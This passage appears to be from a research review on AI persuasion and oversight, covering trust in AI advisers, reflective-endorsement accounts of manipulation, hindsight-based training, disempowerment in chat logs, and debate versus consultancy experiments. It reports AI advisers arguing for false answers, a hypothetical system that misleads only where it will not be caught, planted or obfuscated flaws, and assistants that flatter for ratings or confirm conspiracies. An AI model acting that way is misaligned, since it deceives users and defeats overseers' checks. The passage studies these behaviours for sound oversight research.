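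In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure without feedback, and the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, a good record again made the adviser much more persuasive. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

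A good record also did harm in the third experiment. Two-thirds of the people who had seen the adviser get four answers right let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain about. Their trust responded to the evidence they had, but nothing in that evidence showed that the adviser was about to mislead them.

### What the argument added to trust

The answer-only messages help separate trust in a source from the effect of its arguments. A good record increased people's trust in these messages too, and on the researchers' main measure the increase wasn't clearly smaller than for conversations. So the record seems to have worked much as Hardwig describes, as a reason to accept the answer whatever the argument.

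But conversations persuaded 42% of people overall, while bare answers persuaded only 17%. If people had relied only on their trust in the source, the argument should have made little difference. Since the final answer in this experiment was always false, the additional people persuaded by the argument all accepted a false answer. The two conditions also described the adviser differently, since the answer-only messages came from "an experimental AI assistant", but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

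People without feedback did notice some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet people who had resisted a wrong adviser then trusted it as much as others trusted one that had been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, people can respond to the reasons in each conversation without changing how much they trust the source.

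They were also poor at judging why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the always-wrong adviser rated honest error and instructions to mislead them as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Someone who blames honest error might reasonably keep using the adviser for easier questions, which would be a bad idea if it were misleading her deliberately.

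### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using American adults recruited online. The human advisers were other participants, who got the same instructions to persuade as GPT-5 and often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

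When GPT-5 disagreed with someone in the first conversation, it was already this persuasive, before it had any track record. People generally seem to start with a lot of trust in AI advisers and lose it when they learn about mistakes, rather than build it through experience. A good track record did little to make human advisers more persuasive. One possible reason is that they often couldn't explain why an answer was right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they were defending the truth, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5.

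However, human advisers were less likely than GPT-5 to persuade people of a false answer. In the fifth conversation, humans persuaded 65% of people when defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%, a gap that might be due to chance. Humans persuaded the fewest people, 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had themselves rejected. People may find it hard to argue well for something they don't believe, which would give their listeners some protection that is missing when the adviser is an AI.

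These results make it possible to test Alexander's premise that false arguments sound as convincing as true ones. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. When an AI disagreed with someone, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% of the time if it was false. Suppose such an AI defends the truth half the time. A person who finds herself persuaded should then be

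0.81 / (0.81 + 0.71) ≈ 53%

confident that its answer is true. Being persuaded has told her almost nothing. For people who began 50% confident in their own answer, the researchers' estimates imply an even smaller change, to just over 50%. For those who began 90% confident, the figure is about 56%. Alexander's premise is therefore nearly right for people who are unsure, who are also the people most likely to ask for advice.

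Students who said they had more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly in those fields, but they were not detectably harder to persuade. This differs from what Yeo and colleagues found about familiarity with a topic, perhaps because few of the students had advanced knowledge of any of the fields. Students who enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

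### How far the results apply

The experiments apply most directly to short conversations on questions people care little about. Participants earned nothing for a correct answer, had never dealt with the adviser before and talked to it only five times in one session. A patient choosing a treatment has better reasons to be careful, and someone who has used an assistant for a year may have noticed patterns in its mistakes.

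All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from students at one American university talking to GPT-4.5, now an old model. The fourth experiment used a newer model and a broader group of people, but all of them received feedback. The advisers also defended answers the researchers had assigned, whereas a normal assistant gives its own answer. People may have had little practice in recognising an assistant that is always wrong, because one would be very unusual. But it should also be the easiest kind of bad adviser to recognise, and without feedback people trusted it as much as a good one.

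### What trust needs

A person's trust is reason-responsive only if it depends on a record that would have looked different if the source had been unreliable. Four conversations don't provide much of a record. An adviser that guesses between two answers will get four right in a row about 6% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will do so 41% of the time. To be reasonably sure that an adviser makes mistakes less than 5% of the time, one would need to see about 59 right answers in a row (0.95 to the 59th power is just under 5%). No patient makes 59 comparable treatment decisions, but a hospital can collect that many cases quickly. The patient's trust would then rest on the hospital, which is how Hardwig expects most chains of trust to work.

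The record also has to cover questions like the one being asked. A system that answers 95 easy questions correctly and gets five hard ones wrong has a 95% record, but a patient with a hard question should expect it to be wrong. If she has mainly used the system to explain prescriptions and draft letters, she has learned little about whether it can choose the right statistical correction.

Someone also has to find out which answers were right. Jones and colleagues note that outside an experiment this information often arrives late, reflects many other causes, or never arrives. If the patient recovers, she still won't know whether she would have recovered sooner on the other treatment. Goldman's novice can see that a mechanic's repair worked, but the effects of a medical recommendation may show up only when someone compares many patients.

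A system's good record on questions people can check may be misleading about its reliability on questions they cannot. Suppose developers correct a system whenever people notice a mistake. Its answers will improve on the questions people can check, but its mistakes on other questions will remain. A system that deliberately misleads people only when it is unlikely to be caught would have the same good record. In either case, the patient's evidence that the system is reliable would come from the questions where she needs it least.

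The patient therefore needs a separate reason to expect honest answers to questions that nobody normally checks. Specialists could check a random sample of those answers, whatever the expense, without the system being able to tell which ones they will choose. If 10% of its recommendations were wrong and the specialists could recognise every error, a sample of 50 would contain no errors only about 0.5% of the time. A sample with no errors would therefore give the patient a good reason to accept sixty steps she can't follow. But specialists may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument even with plenty of time. They would then have to judge the recommendations by what happened to the patients who followed them, which could take years.

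## Does it help to ask whether the person would endorse the change later?

Asking this question helps when reliable evidence arrives later, as when someone buys a product and finds out whether it works. Without such evidence, she has to judge the change in her belief with much the same knowledge she had when she accepted the argument, so her approval adds little.

Reflective endorsement is the approval that a person gives, or would give, to a change in belief after learning how it came about and thinking it over. Using it as a test is attractive because nobody has to follow the argument while the AI is making it. The patient can't check sixty steps today, but in a year she may know more about her illness, the system and how it persuaded her. According to Jones and Bergen, rational persuasion preserves autonomy because the person understands how and why her beliefs changed and so comes to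 endorse them.

### Christman on values and their history

The idea comes from theories of personal autonomy, which try to explain what makes a person's values her own. Parents, teachers and friends shape everyone's values, so an outside origin alone can't stop a value from being her own. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, therefore looks at whether the person would accept the way a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions: the person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have if she had paid attention; her lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection; and her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

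Suppose a woman wants to be a doctor because her mother was one. The ambition is her own if she thinks about this history and doesn't mind it. It would not be her own if a hypnotist had given it to her and she would have resisted had she noticed it happening.

Christman's 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, makes alienation the main test of autonomy. Quante (2012) quotes the conditions in full in *Autonomous by default*. A person is autonomous with respect to a value if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically and at length, in a variety of circumstances, on how she came to hold it, provided nothing distorts her reflection. A review of Christman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that alienation is both a judgement and a feeling, in which a person feels constrained by something in herself and firmly wants to reject it.

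Quante objects that this standard is too low because it rules out only deep alienation and ignores the many cases between that and wholehearted approval. A patient who felt uneasy about how a system had convinced her, but didn't firmly reject the belief, would still meet it.

The account is also difficult to apply to arguments about facts. Christman wrote mainly about desires and values, and in 1991 he left open whether his model applied to beliefs. A woman has a good deal of authority over whether she still wants to be a doctor, but not over whether a drug works.

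### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) applies a similar idea to both beliefs and choices. He wants a standard that covers misleading uses of true statements and doesn't require deciding whether an AI has beliefs or intentions.

A statement is deceptive about a question, on his definition, if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further away from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. A person is in semi-ideal conditions if:

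- someone has presented her with all the available information that is relevant to the question or choice
- she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.

These conditions are only semi-ideal because they leave out much that philosophers often include. The person doesn't have information that nobody has made public. She has seen the relevant records but may not have drawn the right conclusions from them. She need not reason well, and her time is limited. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could approximate them with real people and observe what those people conclude.

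He also wants to avoid paternalism. A standard based on what the evidence really supports would allow an AI to hide a vaccine's side effects from people to give them the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

A person in semi-ideal conditions may endorse a choice for her actual self that she would not make in those conditions. For example, a fully informed patient has no reason to order another scan, but she may well think her less informed self should order one.

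The definition also covers exaggeration. Suppose the patient is 50% confident that the recommended treatment is better, and would endorse 70% confidence under semi-ideal conditions, so she starts 20 points away. An argument that raises her confidence to 85% leaves her 15 points away, so it isn't deceptive. One that raises it to 95% leaves her 25 points away, so it is deceptive even though it moved her in the right direction.

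Tarsney prefers this approach to asking whether an AI bypassed someone's deliberation. An AI might be so trustworthy that people simply believed what it told them, and they could still end up with beliefs they would endorse on informed reflection. He thinks that result matters more than how they came to hold the beliefs.

### Three questions to ask the patient

One could ask whether the patient approves of the change some time later, whether she approves after someone tells her how the influence worked, or whether she would approve if she had better information. These questions can have different answers.

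Suppose we simply wait a year and ask her. Her answer will probably depend on whether she has recovered. For illustration, say that the better treatment cures 70% of patients and the worse one 60%, and that she began with no idea which was which. If she recovers, the probability that she took the better treatment is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54%.

If the patient doesn't recover, the chance that she took the better treatment is about 43%. Either way, she learns very little about the advice. Yet 30% of patients who took the better treatment will be ill and may regret following the system's advice. Of those who took the worse one, 60% will have recovered and may be grateful for it.

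Telling the person how the influence worked helps only if the explanation reveals something she would object to. If she learns that the developers rewarded the system only for winning agreement, she may feel alienated from her belief in Christman's sense, although the argument could still be sound. If the system made an honest mistake about a statistical correction, nothing in its aims would bother her, so she would approve of how she came to her belief and keep holding it even though it is false.

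Better information is more promising, because with months to study everything specialists have published, she might find out which correction suits the data. The table compares her likely answers when the argument is sound, when it contains an honest mistake, and when the system planted a flaw.

| What we ask | Sound argument | Honest mistake | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she approve a year later? | Probably, if she recovers | Probably, if she recovers | Probably, if she recovers |
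| Does she approve after learning how the influence worked? | Probably | Probably | No, if she learns about the plant |
| Would she approve under semi-ideal conditions? | Yes, if she could recognise that it is sound | No, if she could recognise the error | No, if she could recognise the error |

Asking whether the person would endorse the change later can distinguish a sound argument from an honest mistake only if we ask what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and only if she would then be able to judge the disputed step.

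### Training an AI on what people think afterwards

There is good experimental evidence that people's approval can change sharply once they learn how a decision turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with AI shopping assistants in *RLHS*. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a conversation before they know its consequences. Their rating depends partly on what they expect to happen, so an assistant can raise it by making them too optimistic. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the researchers' alternative, first shows the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the television a customer bought has the resolution she wanted.

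During training, a second AI model played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. In each scenario, the assistant could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between conversations for each type of advice and used them to train two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

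They also calculated how well each customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated customers became more satisfied, but their average score fell, eventually below zero. When the training used ratings given with hindsight, both satisfaction and the average score rose.

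The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement for a product, asked an assistant about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

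| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well customers really did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally when they made their decisions, but the outcomes later revealed a difference between the assistants. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's satisfaction at the time of the decision was not significantly correlated with how well they had done.

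This strongly supports asking people later, but the shop made that unusually easy because the researchers knew whether each television had the right resolution and told the buyers. In the patient's case, nobody may know which treatment would have worked better.

Simulated outcomes would not fill that gap. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to deceive, because nothing the assistant tells the customer can change the simulated result. That seems right, and it would discourage a system from planting flaws to win approval. But if the simulator has the same unintentional statistical error as the adviser, it will show patients doing well on the worse treatment, and the evaluator will reward the bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when cause and effect are complicated and play out over a long time.

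### Regretted messages and false beliefs

Evidence from ordinary conversations suggests that people often regret actions an AI led them to take, but much less often notice false beliefs it gave them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for signs of disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with inaccurate beliefs or value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or leads her to act in ways that don't fit her values. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude to classify the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

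Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, but it appeared in only 0.076% of them. In those cases, the AI usually validated what the user already suspected and rarely made things up.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average, so users tended to like them at the time.

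The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs of actual harm. Where users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a partner a message the AI had written, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But where users had adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories the AI had confirmed, and most still believed them.

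This contrast supports only limited conclusions. The researchers compared ratings from different conversations, not ratings from the same person before and after she acted, and they included only conversations that users had chosen to rate. They also identified harmful actions partly from expressions of regret, so poor ratings for those conversations are to be expected. This method would miss people who regretted a message but never told Claude.

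Even so, it is unsurprising that the false beliefs persist. A person whose partner stops answering her has evidence that the message was a mistake, but someone who falsely believes that her colleagues are spying on her judges the conversation by that belief and thinks the AI helped her see the truth.

Current training may not correct for this. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

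### Would more time and information be enough?

More time would help the listeners in the political conversations, who could have looked up all the AI's claims in an afternoon. Their approval the next day would be worth much more than their approval at the end of the conversation.

The patient needs knowledge as well as time. If she spent months learning statistics, she might judge the correction for herself, but Tarsney's conditions don't guarantee that she would understand what she read. She might instead find a specialist's article saying that the correction is wrong for this kind of data. She would then have to decide whether to trust the specialist, much as she did with the AI. With an obfuscated argument, even the specialists may not know which step is wrong.

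One can reply that she doesn't have to find the flaw. Under semi-ideal conditions she would also learn how often long arguments of this kind are wrong, and she might conclude that she should be only 55% confident. If the AI's argument raised her confidence from 50% to 90%, it was deceptive on Tarsney's definition, because it moved her from five points away from the confidence she would endorse to 35 points away.

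This is a real advantage over the bypassing-reason test. But if she can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one even under semi-ideal conditions, Tarsney's definition also counts a sound argument as deceptive when it raises her confidence to 90%. The definition would then protect her from overconfidence but wouldn't help her decide which arguments to accept. An honest system could avoid deceiving her by telling her how little confidence its argument should give someone in her position, provided she believed that warning.

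Reflection also requires people to know how they came to their beliefs. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses the worry that accounts like his assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The patient may sincerely say that she accepted the recommendation because of the trial data, when in fact the length of the argument convinced her.

### When the influence changes the judge

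An influence can also change the standards by which a person later judges it. Christman raises this problem for Robert Young's view that people are autonomous if they still identify with their desires after learning what produced them. He objects that severe enough conditioning could produce that identification too. Someone could then know where her desires came from and approve of them because of the conditioning.

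The system could have a milder effect on the patient's later judgment. She had never heard of informative censoring before the system explained it, so all she knows about handling missing data comes from the argument she is supposed to judge. If she reviews the sixty steps a year later, she may approve of the wrong correction because the system taught her that careful people do it this way.

Christman's answer is to exclude distorted reflection. But we would then need to know which influences distort reflection and which improve it, and that is close to the question we started with. Using the person's earlier standards doesn't work either, because good influences can change those standards too. A student who takes a good statistics course will judge arguments differently afterwards, and she shouldn't have to judge the course by what she knew before it.

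A better test would vary who informs the patient. Christman's later account already requires reflection in a variety of conditions. If she still accepted the correction after learning statistics from a textbook and from a teacher who had never seen the argument, her approval would depend much less on the system. This test can't help someone who has come to distrust every other source, as some users in Sharma and colleagues' study may have.

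### Good outcomes from unfair methods

A person may be glad of a change that someone brought about unfairly. Suppose the system talks the patient into the better treatment with the substitute argument that newer treatments work better. She later recovers, studies the evidence and endorses her choice. On the trickery account, the system still manipulated her.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats harm from the process of persuasion as a separate category. It argues that deception always causes a lot of this harm because it bypasses people's rational decision-making. On that view, the patient's later gratitude can't make the conversation fair.

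Tarsney has a partial reply, because his definition applies to one question at a time. The argument was deceptive about whether newer treatments work better, since she would reject that claim under semi-ideal conditions, even though it wasn't deceptive about which treatment she should take. His definition therefore covers more unfair methods than a test of the final choice alone. It would still miss a system that frightened her into the right choice without leaving her with any false belief.

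Tarsney's definition also counts some fair methods as deceptive. An honest mistake is deceptive if it tends to lead people away from what they would endorse. He accepts this because he wants to protect people from misleading systems, whether or not anyone is to blame. That is a sensible aim for a safety standard, but it means failing his test isn't evidence of manipulation in the ordinary sense.

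### Who explains the influence?

Someone has to tell the person how the influence worked, and that explanation can persuade her too. For example, the corrective conversations that left people believing conspiracy theories less than they did at the start may have worked partly because they came last.

Tarsney expects AI systems to do much of the explaining. He proposes "defensive systems" that would attach assessments and missing context to what other AI systems write. Developers could train these by rewarding comments that move people towards the conclusions others reached after a long inquiry. But if a defensive system told the patient that the first AI's correction was wrong, she couldn't check that either.

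He thinks defensive systems would have a natural advantage, because it is generally easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would hold under semi-ideal conditions than away from them. The conspiracy experiments are evidence against a large advantage, at least in short conversations, since GPT-4o was about as persuasive arguing for conspiracy theories as against them when it could lie.

Facts about the persuader are easier to check than another argument. Tarsney suggests requiring AI-generated content to come with the exact version of the model, the prompt that produced it and the full unedited output. The patient could then read any instruction to favour the more profitable treatment. The disclosure wouldn't reveal an honest mistake or a bad habit the system picked up in training, but such an instruction would give her a reason for suspicion that she could understand in a minute.

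She could also ask the AI whether a day of independent research would significantly change her mind. Tarsney finds this idea, which comes from Owain Evans and colleagues, useful but insufficient. Users may not think to ask, and a capable system might mislead them without saying anything plainly false.

### Where later evidence arrives

Later endorsement is most informative when the person learns the outcome from a source other than the persuader, and the outcome would have looked different if the claim had been false. These conditions hold for claims about a shopper's television or a computer program that either runs or crashes, and for forecasts about a particular date. On questions like these, people can also learn how much to trust an adviser, which they failed to do in experiments without feedback.

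Many other questions meet the conditions only in part. Someone who sends her partner a message written by an AI gets a reply within hours, but she never sees the reply to the message she would have written herself. An investor learns her return but can't easily separate good advice from luck. A conspiracy theory may never meet the second condition if its believers treat all contrary evidence as part of the plot.

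The patient could learn little from her own recovery, but a hospital can compare many patients. If one treatment cures 70% of patients and the other 60%, the hospital would need to randomly assign about 360 patients to each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It could then learn that the system's advice was wrong even if nobody found the faulty step, though too late for the patients who had already followed the advice.

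Researchers can also approximate Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions without waiting for outcomes, by recording people's beliefs before they talk to an AI, again afterwards, and a third time after giving them the relevant documents and plenty of time. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours of people's time for a single model, which makes it unrealistic to do for every model and modified version. A hospital that uses one system for a few recurring decisions could manage with far less. It could let a small random sample of patients spend a week with the published research and an independent statistician, then see how many still accept the recommendation.

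## Does hearing an opposing AI restore people's ability to judge?

Hearing an opposing AI restores some of people's ability to judge, at least when they lack facts that the opponent can show them. In most experiments, people who heard both sides were about ten percentage points more accurate than people who heard a single adviser equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. There is much less evidence that an opponent helps people who couldn't follow the reasoning even if they had all the facts.

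The idea is that recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. The patient could read all sixty steps without noticing the wrong correction, because she doesn't know where to look. An opposing system might tell her that the correction assumes the people who left the trial were no sicker than those who stayed, and point her to the page of the trial report that shows they were sicker. She could then see the problem in a minute. This wouldn't work for an obfuscated argument, because the opponent couldn't find the flaw either.

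### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

Debate gives a judge both information and an opposing adviser, so comparing it with no help at all wouldn't show which of the two made the difference. Researchers therefore usually compare it with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer and nobody replies. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training on human approval. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer in ordinary use is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

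To compare debate fairly with advice from a single consultant, researchers have to know the right answer, and the judge has to lack some information that the debaters have. Otherwise her accuracy may only reflect what she already knew. The two methods should also involve similar effort. Michael and colleagues let a consultant write twice as much per turn as each debater, so that judges could get the same amount of text in each round.

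### Debates about stories the judge can't read

Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. These arguments did not help people who hadn't read the full text choose the right answer. The researchers added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

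Michael and colleagues got a better result with questions from the same collection. They chose questions about science-fiction stories that most people got wrong after 45 seconds of reading but everyone got right with unlimited time. The judges never saw the story. Debaters could quote short passages from it, and the software marked genuine quotations so that judges could recognize them. Judges could ask questions and stop at any time, and they learned the right answer afterwards. The 19 participants served as both judges and debaters. Twelve were students on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team.

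Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Debate lost this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. They were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. They used the same kind of stories and limited every transcript to 900 words. They trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who gave good explanations and tended to agree with the others. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and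 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

It isn't certain why the later debates worked, because they were longer than those of Parrish and colleagues and differed in other details. Verified quotations were probably essential. As Khan and colleagues acknowledge, without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge couldn't find out.

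But quotations weren't enough by themselves. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than two human debaters did together (402 characters against 362), yet their judges did worse. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Verifying quotations stops a debater from inventing evidence, but the debater can still mislead by choosing which genuine passages to quote. An opponent can supply the passage that the other side left out.

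### Judges who already have an opinion

The stories were fictional, so the judges had no opinions about them beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied claims about COVID-19, such as that cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim for three rounds, citing sources.

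Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptical and mainstream judges each gained about seven points from debate. But sceptics also improved after consultancy, so they were only 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Among mainstream judges the difference was 15.2 points, about half of it because consultancy had made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, it changed the judge's mind about 60% of the time.

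In this version of the study, only AI judges assessed claims about climate change. The abstract of the conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes work on both subjects.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the most recent experiments, in which the researchers did not hide a text from the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about developments in science and technology, such as exascale computers, in turns of at most 100 words. Among the 92 people who judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

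Here is how accurate the judges were at the end of each experiment:

| Subject and debaters | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19, GPT-4o (2025) | 60% | 70% |
| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 49% | 58% |

The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. With so few judges, the final nine-point gap could easily be random variation. Researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size.

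However, the reported percentages imply a much clearer difference among people who were right at the start. After a debate, 4 of 38 gave up their correct answer, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. Among those who started out wrong, 19 of 54 corrected themselves after a debate and 16 of 39 after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also found that debate led fewer people to abandon a right answer, whatever their initial confidence, but was not clearly better than consultancy at correcting wrong ones. An opponent may therefore mainly protect people from being talked out of correct answers. That would do little for the patient, who has no idea which treatment is better. The story experiments are more encouraging for her, because those judges also began with almost no idea of the answer.

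### Advisers that are usually right

Consultancy is an unusually bad adviser, because it defends the wrong answer half the time. The human consultants in Michael's experiment fooled judges about 40% of the time when they were dishonest. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with those. Suppose instead that the adviser had been right 86% of the time and that judges had treated it in the same way. Their accuracy would have been

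0.86 × 88% + 0.14 × 60% ≈ 84%,

which is the same as for debate. Judges would also have scored 86% by accepting everything the adviser told them. But adding an opponent would still have changed which errors they made. When the adviser was wrong, they would have been right 84% of the time instead of 60%, at the cost of a few more errors when it was right.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested people with an adviser that was usually right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, after talking to GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. That half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone. So reading both arguments gave people no clear advantage over accepting the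 model's answer.

One argument for each side is a much weaker test than a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out better methods. But they also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. They suspect many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. This can raise average accuracy without helping anyone detect a bad argument.

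### Missing facts and difficult reasoning

Michael et al. and Khan et al. studied an information gap, in which the judge lacks facts that would let her answer the question. In their studies, anyone who had read the story could have answered. In a reasoning gap, the judge has all the relevant facts but can't work out what follows from them. Both teams warn that their results may not carry over to differences in reasoning ability.

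The 2026 experiments had no hidden text, but they mostly tested an information gap too. One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest side mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other side argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembered Concorde could decide between them without following any difficult reasoning.

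The patient lacks information, and she also can't evaluate the reasoning. Suppose the first system replies that its correction is valid even if sicker people left the trial, because the analysis includes their last test results. The opponent answers that these results don't capture enough of the difference. Both quote real statistical papers accurately, and she can read every document and still not know who is right.

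An opposing AI helps a listener only if she can tell valid objections from invalid ones. Suppose half the arguments she hears are sound, and the opponent always identifies a real flaw if there is one and otherwise makes up an objection. If she accepts 55% of the valid objections and 45% of the invalid ones, an argument is only 55% likely to be sound when she rejects the objection to it. She may also make mistakes when checking an objection herself, which is why *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats human error in carrying out a check as a separate source of failure.

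In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on questions about a text hidden from the judge, but results were mixed on tasks with no hidden information, including mathematics, coding and logic. AI judges may differ from people, but these mixed results are a reason to doubt that debate's success with stories will carry over to reasoning gaps. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the more general concern that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are beyond her ability to reason.

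### An experiment with nothing hidden

To study a reasoning gap in people, researchers could give lay judges the full argument, the data, the relevant textbooks and several hours. They would use questions that specialists have settled, such as which statistical correction suits a particular trial, and keep only those that the judges still get wrong about half the time. If debate then improved accuracy, the debaters would probably have done more than reveal a missing fact.

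The researchers would randomly assign people to judge alone, with a consultant or with two debaters, and give everyone the same amount of time. They should also include an adviser that gives its own best answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar change in experiments with AI judges, so that consultancy doesn't look bad just because the AI had to defend falsehoods.

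A further test could separate finding a flaw from recognising it. Researchers would show judges a single step and tell them that an opponent had objected to it, but not why. Half the steps would be flawed and half sound. If judges rejected both kinds equally often, knowing where to look would not have been enough for them to recognise the flaw. The researchers could then add the opponent's explanation and see whether judges could tell flawed steps from sound ones. Specialists would have to check that the explanation was correct, since judges can't be blamed for missing a flaw that nobody properly explained to them.

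The physics debates that Barnes and her colleagues ran are the closest attempt so far, because the judges could read the whole question but found the reasoning difficult. However, the team was mainly looking for rules that worked, and had no consultancy group for comparison.

### Do judges respond to reasons or to skill?

A debater can win because it has better reasons or because it is better at arguing. Khan and colleagues reduced the difference in skill by having copies of the same model debate each other. They also found, using AI judges, that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate. Jones and colleagues, whose advisers also had no opponent, suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. An opponent could then matter more.

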